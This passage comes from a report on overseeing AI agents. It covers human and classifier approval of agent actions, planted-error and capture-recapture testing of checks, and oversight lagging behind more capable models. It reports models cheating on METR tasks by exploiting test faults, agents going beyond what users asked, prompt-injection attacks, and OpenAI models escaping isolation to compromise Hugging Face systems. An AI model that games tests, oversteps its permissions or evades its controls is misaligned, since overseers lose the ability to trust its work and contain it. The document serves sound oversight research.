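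A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. People who often handed long tasks to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

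### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An agent can do harm, such as deleting a file, before anyone reads its finished work. Many coding agents therefore ask permission before they run a command (a typed instruction to the computer) or open something sensitive. This applies the "approve everything" choice to steps instead of results.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained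 when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

The survey relies on what volunteers said about themselves, so the percentages are rough. According to the survey, though, reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code it hands over.

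Part of the problem is that approval requests often tell the reviewer too little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products are a single line of raw command, which is less informative than other kinds of request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on people's files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had shown a command but not its effect on the files. The paper concludes that too many uninformative requests drive people to allow everything.

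Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that approval requests make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be tired of it, and may not want it approved permanently. A system that learns what to allow from past approvals could therefore be learning from requests the user approved without reading.

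An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking less often would solve this. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned job, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

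One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to people, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of requests that people should have refused from 39% to 70%, but the second group blocked 54% of the bad ones, no better than the first. Removing routine requests did not help when people saw nothing wrong with the remaining ones.

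A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the group chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, which left nearly all the decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of the seven excessive actions overall.

Some of these approvals surely reflected personal preference. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The result therefore applies less to errors nobody wants, such as a double payment, than to cases where the reviewer has to remember what the worker was supposed to do. Showing the original task beside the proposed action in the approval request makes this easier.

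Asking people to review larger decisions may also help. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Plans probably need changes more often, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But a plan does contain choices that the user can disagree with.

### Letting a model approve the routine actions

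Those two figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a model would take over most of the approvals. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans send risky actions to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the same default beyond programming, to most of its Claude apps.

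Anthropic justified the change by comparing the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Adding human review to the classifier would have achieved very little. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, people refused six, or 5%. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The few testers who paid attention mostly caught commands the classifier would have blocked anyway.

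The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This gives a rough indication of how much a person can check, though the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

These testers probably did worse than a careful employee would, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that the comparison favours. Its evidence from real use also favours the classifier, but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing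 different work.

Anthropic's own earlier test was less favorable. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published when the feature was introduced in March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, and the set leaves out dangerous actions that everybody missed, so the test can't show that the classifier is better than people at catching dangerous actions. The post acknowledges that someone who now reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier.

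In an independent test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the system 128 tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent was allowed to go. The miss rate was 81.0%, far worse than Anthropic's 17%. The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure, because the tasks were so different from ordinary use. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In a later exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

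This classifier's miss rate has been 7%, 11%, 17% or 81%, depending on its version and the test. A firm should use the rate from the test whose cases most resemble its own. A tired person is much worse than this classifier at catching obviously dangerous commands. Neither has a good record with unclear instructions, and writing clearer ones may be the cheapest improvement.

The classifier is also relevant to whether a model can check its own work, because it is a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) and may share some of the agent's habits. Anthropic shows it only what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the material the agent has read, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Restoring the omitted text made the classifier do worse on Anthropic's test of real cases, which fits the evidence that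 models judge work more leniently in the conversation that produced it.

The check has two stages. A quick first review errs on the side of blocking, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false alarm rate of 8.5%. A slower second review of only the flagged actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. This follows Sah and Stiglitz's rule that either reviewer may approve, and it produces the trade-off they predicted.

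OpenAI has a similar system for its Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little harm. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. In four of the seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it asked the user. Users therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

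The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely interrupts people but is weak evidence of good judgment, because users approve almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against hidden instructions (prompt injection). Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time with the classifier off and never with it on, so nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

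With either system, the few requests that reach a person are more likely to deserve attention, but that person gets less practice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's old argument that automating routine work takes away the experience people need when they have to step in. A payments clerk who sees three odd invoices a month will know less about ordinary ones than a clerk who enters 200 a week. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

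### Keeping reviewers effective

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies for missed errors that have failed in the laboratory. People still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones when they had to wait before answering, when they were shown which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, and when the picture was split into two halves. Filming them improved their searching in general but did not remove this difference. Having two people search gave mixed results, much like having a second nurse check in a hospital.

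Planted errors have done better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T on 10% of the screens. When the researchers scattered 50 extra screens with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards where each planted T had been, the students found more of the real ones. They raised hardly any false alarms. (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version, with bursts of frequent targets, did increase them.)

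The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped little with the Os. Planting a target appears to make people think it is more common, so they look out for its features. A firm that plants only tax mistakes should therefore not expect its reviewers to notice more double payments.

Airports in many countries already do something like this. Their software projects false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and measure each one's performance. In mammography, planted cases may be no better than the usual alternative of having two people read each scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not catch more cancers with planted cases than with two people reading each scan.

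The invoice firm could add 15 planted errors to its monthly sample of 130 accepted entries. This would cost an extra $75 and raise the share of wrong entries in what the reviewer reads from 2.3% to about 12%. The firm should plant the errors it most fears, including a changed bank account, and must remove the planted entries before anyone pays them. They would also show how many errors the reviewer misses.

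The case for smaller batches is more indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 requests, and 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes hard to review. A firm could reasonably give reviewers 30 invoices at a time. The same reasoning supports rotating reviewers, as casinos rotate their dealers. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted targets to tell when a particular person needs a break, which seems more sensible than giving everyone the same schedule.

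Requiring a reason for each approval can help if the reviewer has to look at the work to write it, which isn't the case for a reason like "Looks correct". Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without checking them. They think the comparison gives people something concrete to check. The invoice software could require the reviewer to type the amount from the bill before it shows the model's entry, as in an independent double check of a medicine. A free-text box is easier to cheat, because a busy approver can have a model write the reasons. One answer that Wu and colleagues discarded from their survey began "A strong survey response would be:" and was apparently written by a model.

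Reviewers should also learn how accurate their reviews were. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved after they saw their results, but invoice reviewers normally don't see theirs. If a supplier returns a double payment in June, the person who approved it in April should find out.

### Who answers for an approval

Putting a person's name on an approval can make them more careful. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of Microsoft developers who would accept less autonomy for an AI system when they were responsible for the outcome. But a name on a form doesn't show that the person could have found the error. If the firm gives a clerk 875 entries on a Friday afternoon and blames the clerk for the 20 bad ones, its control is no better than before.

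It would be fairer to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the error. Approvers should answer for the entries they had the time and information to judge. A manager who decides that payments below $20,000 need no human review should answer for the errors that get through as a result, and so should a manager who sets the approvers' workload. The model can't be held responsible, and the vendor's responsibility depends on the contract.

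Some errors call for a more senior approver, so a company might require an experienced engineer to sign off on any change that a model helped a junior colleague write. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since advanced programmers missed fewer of the hidden faults than beginners did. But they still missed 43%, and a senior engineer who has to approve every small change will soon be in the same position as Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth request. The rule makes more sense for changes that could take down a service than for every change a model helped write.

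Anyone accountable for an approval needs a record of what the approver saw, what they compared it with, how long they took and which version of the model produced the work. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

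## Testing whether the check works

A log of approvals shows that a person or a model looked at each entry, but not how many errors they missed. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires auditors of a company's internal controls to test both the design and the operation of a control under its standard *AS 2201*. The design is sound if the control would catch the errors that matter when competent people operate it as prescribed, and the operation is sound if they do operate it that way.

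A check's design and its operation can fail independently. If the invoice firm's check is designed to compare each entry only with its own bill, it will never find a bill entered twice, however reliably it runs. A check designed to search earlier entries will still find no duplicates if its connection to the accounts has been timing out since March and the software treats a failed search as "no duplicate found".

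An auditor can often judge a control's design with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin into the accounts with the same documents and software the staff use. To test whether the control works in practice, an auditor can ask people, watch them, inspect records or perform the control again. The PCAOB lists these from the weakest evidence to the strongest and says that asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. Asking a model whether it compared the entry with the purchase order is the weakest kind of test. Reading the log to see whether it opened the purchase order is better, and redoing the comparison to see whether its verdict was right is better still.

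The PCAOB also notes that concluding a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding it works. A firm already knows it has a problem if a check misses five errors out of ten, but a check that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to give the check errors that the firm has made on purpose:

1. A person confirms several hundred recent entries against the original documents.
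2. The person changes some of them, imitating the mistakes in the firm's log and the ones it most fears, and keeps a private list of the changes.
3. The firm sends the changed and unchanged entries through the check among ordinary work, with the usual instructions, records and settings, and removes them before anyone pays them.
4. It calculates a miss rate for each kind of error from the changed entries, and a false alarm rate from the unchanged ones.
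5. Whenever a supplier, a department or an auditor later reports a real error, someone looks up what the check concluded about it and adds the case to the next test.
6. The firm repeats the test after any change of model, instructions or task.

Suppose the check catches all 300 planted errors. This doesn't prove that its miss rate is zero. If the miss rate is *m*, and the errors are independent tests of the check, then

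chance of catching all *n* errors = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

A check with a 1% miss rate has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300. A higher miss rate would make that even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For samples of more than about 30, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note written largely for surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, credits this rule of thumb to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

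The limit for each kind of error is much weaker. The table shows what the firm would learn if it planted 300 errors in the same proportions as in its weekly log and the check caught every one.

| Kind of error | Planted | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost centre | 180 | 1.7% |
| Total with tax entered as total without tax | 75 | 3.9% |
| Misread amount | 30 | 9.5% |
| Bill entered twice | 15 | 18.1% |

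The firm would know more about its $5 mistakes than about its $300 ones. It would do better to plant 100 double entries, which would lower that limit to about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that each planted error is a separate test. If all 100 double entries come from one supplier with clearly printed bill numbers, the firm has more or less run one test 100 times. If the firm rewrites the checker's instructions until the check catches all 300 errors, the 1% limit no longer applies, because the firm chose those instructions for their success on those errors. It then needs to test the check on a new set of errors.

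*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which deals with medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a study that found none. The equivalent for a planted-error test is to ask how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. In 1972, Mills proposed that software engineers plant errors in a program before testing it and use the share that testers find to estimate the number of real errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a later objection that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones.

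A check can look far better than it is if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose it catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%, and also catches 63 real errors in the same week. If it catches real errors at the same rate, there were 70 and it missed seven. But if there were 100, it missed 37.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching another group. The larger the share of marked animals in the second group, the smaller the population is likely to be. The same method, called capture-recapture, can be used to estimate the total number of errors from what two reviewers find, by treating an error they both find as an animal caught twice.

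Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a batch of invoices and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are common to both. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors. If she also found half of all the errors, there must be 60:

estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Together they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain.

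The first "reviewer" can be the automatic check and the second a person. If the check caught 20 of the 30 errors that the person found, its miss rate is about 33%. This gives the firm an estimate based on real errors, without an answer key. But the person has to read the accepted entries as well as the rejected ones, and must not see the check's verdicts.

The formula is unreliable when there are few errors, and it gives no answer if the reviewers found none in common. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) recommends a correction by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This changes the estimate in the example above from 60 to 59.5. If the reviewers had found four and three errors, with one in common, it would change the estimate from 12 to 9.

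Basin introduced the version with two testers in 1973. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, in which several people separately read a design or document and look for defects. Eick and colleagues didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Later researchers compared the estimates with known totals and found that they tend to be too low, mainly because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Even if the two reviewers work separately, each will find about 50 errors, and about 34 of those will be the same, mostly easy ones. The formula then gives a total of 74. The reviewers have found 66 between them, so eight seem to remain, but the real number is 34.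 Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions, and they improved the results with a correction based on past experience.

Briand and colleagues tested several formulas on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had read, each containing between 15 and 29 known defects. They combined the readers' results into imaginary teams of different sizes. With fewer than four readers, no formula was accurate enough to be useful. With three, the best formula's estimate was typically 27% too low. With four or more, the formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did best.

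El-Emam and Laitenberger reach a more favourable conclusion about teams of two. They used simulated inspections to test whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. Chapman's formula did better than the common practice of never inspecting again, though that practice is easy to beat. The two results are compatible, because an estimate can be too low and still be high enough to justify another inspection.

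Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the batch in the first example also contains 20 wrong cost centres that neither reviewer could recognise, the formula still gives 60, and 30 errors remain instead of 10. The estimate also falls if the reviewers talk to each other and find more of the same errors. If the overlap rises from 20 errors to 28, the formula gives 43, and the batch looks almost clean. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on cost centres, because they will have few errors in common.

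Song's experiment with 150 planted errors shows what this could mean for models. A fresh copy of Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, for an estimated total of 102. For the best pair of fresh copies, the estimate is 71 or 77, depending on which run was the second. A firm that used two copies of one model to estimate its remaining errors would have concluded that about 10 were left, when 86 were. Song's records have gaps, but one would expect a lower estimate from reviewers with the same weights. The firm should generally treat such an estimate as a minimum, and use a person or a quite different model as the second reviewer.

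### Testing a self-check on its own errors

To test a same-conversation check, the firm could store a set of wrong entries, insert each one into a conversation as if the model had written it, and ask for a verdict. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it can make the check look better than it is, because self-attribution bias is strongest on work that the model has just produced. Testing with errors that a person planted has the same weakness.

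Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test on fixed examples may also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the model rates each entry from 0 to 10 and the firm accepts anything rated 7 or more. In a test on a clerk's old mistakes, wrong entries typically get a 5, so few pass. If the model rates its own wrong entries two points higher than the clerk's, a typical one will get a 7 and pass.

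The firm therefore has to let the model make its own mistakes. It can give the model 3,000 of last year's bills and have an ordinary program compare the new entries with last year's accounts. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, this will produce about 300 mismatches. A person decides which entry is correct in each mismatch, which costs about $1,500 at $5 per decision. The firm then continues each of the 3,000 conversations with its usual request for a check, and counts the misses and false alarms. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that last year's clerk also made, so the person should also reread a sample of the matching entries.

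Khullar and colleagues also needed enough wrong answers, so they chose programming problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The firm could similarly choose difficult bills, but the miss rate for those may differ from the rate in an ordinary week.

A fresh-copy check needs the same test, because the copy can also be lenient towards its own habitual errors.

### Replaying past failures

A firm can also take past errors that did real damage and see whether the check would have stopped them. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every code change by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website for its assistant.

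All of these bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the replay measures what an extra check adds to the existing ones, which is what a buyer needs to know. The check missed about two thirds of the bugs, but catching the rest is useful because every earlier control had missed them.

A set of past incidents contains only harmful changes, so it can't show how often the reviewer would have objected to harmless ones. It also leaves out bugs whose damage nobody noticed. It can't show that an engineer would have acted on the warning, especially if it had arrived with ten false ones. If the model's training data included a public account of an incident or the corrected code, the model may identify the bug from memory instead of by reviewing the code.

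The replay is also weaker evidence about self-checking than it seems. Anthropic presents it as Claude catching mistakes that the company's engineers missed. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged, so replaying an incident from that period tests a model as a check on people. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. The reviewer now works mostly on Claude's code and may share the blind spots that produced the errors in it.

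For its own replay, the invoice firm could mix 30 payments that went wrong last year with 300 ordinary ones. It should restore the records as they were on the day of each payment. Otherwise, the check could use information that wasn't available then, such as a supplier's bank details that have since been corrected. The result will be rough. If the check catches 10 of the 30, the true share of such errors it catches could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

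### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the check that was tested and the kind of work it was tested on. The PCAOB says a control becomes riskier when the type or volume of transactions changes, when the control itself changes, or when the key people who perform it change. A new version of a model is a change of the last kind, even if the vendor keeps the same product name. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that the GAO's 2025 standards cover documenting a process for assessing changes, so that an agency can adapt its controls quickly.

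A change to the worker matters as much as a change to the checker. If a new worker makes fewer slips but more errors of interpretation, the check's overall miss rate can rise even though the check hasn't changed. A new supplier, tax rate or file format for purchase orders can also raise the miss rate.

The firm should run the old and new versions on the same entries and look at every item on which the verdicts differ. Even if both versions catch 270 of 300 errors, the new one may have stopped missing 20 wrong cost centres and started missing 20 double payments. Running 300 wrong entries and 300 right ones costs $30 at five cents each, so the firm can afford to do this every time it changes the wording. Preparing the entries costs more, but the firm can reuse them.

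The firm shouldn't rely only on the reused set, though, because people will gradually adjust the check to suit it. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. The firm could keep one set for comparing versions and make a small new one each time to measure the miss rate.

### When nobody can cheaply supply the right answers

All of these tests except capture-recapture require somebody to know which work is right. The correct invoice amount is on the bill, but two experienced accountants might disagree about the cost centre. The firm can have both accountants assign cost centres to the same 200 invoices without seeing each other's answers or the model's, then ask the department that made each purchase to settle any differences. If the accountants disagree on 8% of the invoices, the firm should be suspicious of any claim to have measured the model's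 errors much more precisely than that.

Expert answers can be very expensive. The experts who graded proofs for Pandit and colleagues needed about 16 minutes for each step. A firm facing this expense can test fewer items and focus the experts' time on the kinds of error that would do the most harm.

Sometimes the firm learns only later whether the work was correct. A supplier's statement at the end of the month may reveal a double payment, or a department head may object to a charge in the quarterly budget. The firm can store the check's verdicts and score them against what it learns. This is slow, and it works only for errors that somebody eventually notices.

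Another model can supply the answers. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether its programming agent succeeded in a session. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but some of that rise could come from errors that both the agent and the judge overlook. Another of the company's tests used a better arrangement. Models proposed the next step in 129 research sessions, and the judging model could see how each session had turned out, which the models making the proposals could not. In both cases, people should regrade a random sample to find out how often the judge is wrong.

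Planted errors help a little with work that has no agreed answer. A firm can put a false sales figure into a strategy memo and see whether the checker notices, but it can't plant a bad strategy without knowing which strategies are bad. If the firm can't get the right answers, even for a sample, it doesn't know the check's miss rate and should give the model's approval little weight.

### Signs of a failing check

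Between tests, the firm can watch for changes in its ordinary records. Each change could have an innocent explanation, so the table also gives a way to check whether it does.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals approach 100% | The worker has improved | Plant errors and see whether the check still rejects them |
| Complaints rise while rejections fall | Suppliers have found an easier way to complain | Look up the check's verdict on each error behind a complaint |
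| People overturn most rejections | The worker now makes few errors | Have someone who can't see the verdicts redo a sample |
| More evidence comes back "unknown" | New suppliers don't have complete records yet | Look up several of the missing records by hand |
| Reviews take much less time | The software has become faster | Read the logs to see whether the checker still opens the records |

The firm can work out how many approvals to expect. The strong check in the earlier examples rejects 5% of correct entries, so even with a perfect worker it would accept only about 95% of entries. If it starts to accept 99%, a better worker can't be the whole explanation. Either the check has become more lenient, or the invoices have changed so that it rejects fewer correct entries.

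The PCAOB tells auditors to judge a faulty control by how likely it is to let an error through and how large that error could be, whether or not one has occurred. If a firm's search for duplicate bills stopped working in March, the firm should repair it and recheck every payment made since then, even if no supplier has reported being paid twice.

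## Keeping controls in step with more capable models

A control can become inadequate without anyone weakening it. Suppose the invoice firm switches to a model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 entries instead of 100. If the strong check still misses 20% of them, 10 errors get through each week instead of 20. But if the new model's errors are harder to spot and the check misses 40%, 20 get through, as before. If the firm then doubles the number of invoices it gives the model, 40 get through.

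The weekly harm is

harm = items × error rate × miss rate × average cost of an error

A more capable model usually lowers the error rate, but it can raise the other three. The firm gives it more work because the work is cheap. The easy errors disappear first, and managers trust the model with larger payments.

A model's oversight tooling is the tests, monitors, reviewers and records that people use to follow what it does. This tooling might fall behind more capable models for several reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

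| Reason for the lag | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Output grows faster than reviewing time | Measured, mostly in software |
| The remaining errors are harder to see | Partly measured, in separate experiments |
| Tests reach their ceiling | Measured |
| New abilities allow actions that no control covers | Documented in particular cases |
| Firms earn from capability sooner than from controls | Mostly argued |

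### Output and reviewing time

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

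If reviewing hours per developer had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent about 48% as much time on each request as before. The requests also became longer. Each developer changed about 5,200 lines of code a month before the target and 12,500 in April 2026, so reviewers would have spent about 42% as much time on each line.

The company found more people to review requests, but not enough. The number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work.

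| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still commented on roughly two thirds more requests than before, but the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The study can't establish exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI alone multiplied output by 1.46. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so output would probably grow less at most firms. But reviewers have to handle the extra requests whatever the cause.

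Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose and people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments per line are a weaker measure, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may write nothing. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before models produce work that experts cannot understand.

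### What flat revert rates show

The quality measures at He and colleagues' company barely changed. The share of requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share of requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers would keep it high. The revert rate is more useful. If automatic review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would presumably have undone them. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

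A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence against a slow decline, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, and people notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 6% but people notice and revert only a third, the revert rate is still 2%. The share they notice could fall this way if fewer people read the code and know how it should behave.

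Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for requests in general. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Somewhat reassuringly, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written request with a fix than with a new feature. But none of these measures counts undiscovered security holes, or code that will be expensive to maintain in two years.

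Even if the error rate stayed constant, harm at this company would increase, because three times as many changes would contain about three times as many faults.

How quickly developers merge a request isn't a good measure of review quality either, because a quick merge could mean that the change was simple or that nobody looked closely. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' requests faster on average than people's. It suggests that the agents' requests may have been narrower.

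### When a test reaches its limit

Several experiments support the idea that the remaining errors are harder to see. People miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones, checkers have more trouble with errors from strong models, and more capable models share more of their mistakes. But these experiments didn't follow the same work through several generations of models, so they don't show how much a firm's miss rate will rise after an upgrade. The firm has to measure the rise itself, and its tests may stop working.

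METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can run.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking a task's rules. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of agent software. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

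| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

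According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. A model that succeeds on 55% of such tasks would solve all five about one time in 20, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence of how reliable the model is.

METR still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. This made METR more dependent on information from the company whose model it was judging. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

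### Actions that no control covers

A more capable model can also do things its predecessor couldn't, and there may be no tests for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a difficult problem for a long time. When employees used it, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

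A model that works through more steps can pose more risk even if each step is no riskier. If each step independently has a one in 1,000 chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one is about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000. Tests that use only short tasks would probably miss a problem that is likely to occur in long ones.

A much more serious failure came in July 2026 and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging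 Face breach* (2026) adds that the models reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service.

OpenAI had received warnings. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI's teams didn't raise the alarm over misaligned agent activity in late May. Axios reports that a security monitoring tool also produced an alert on 27 June.

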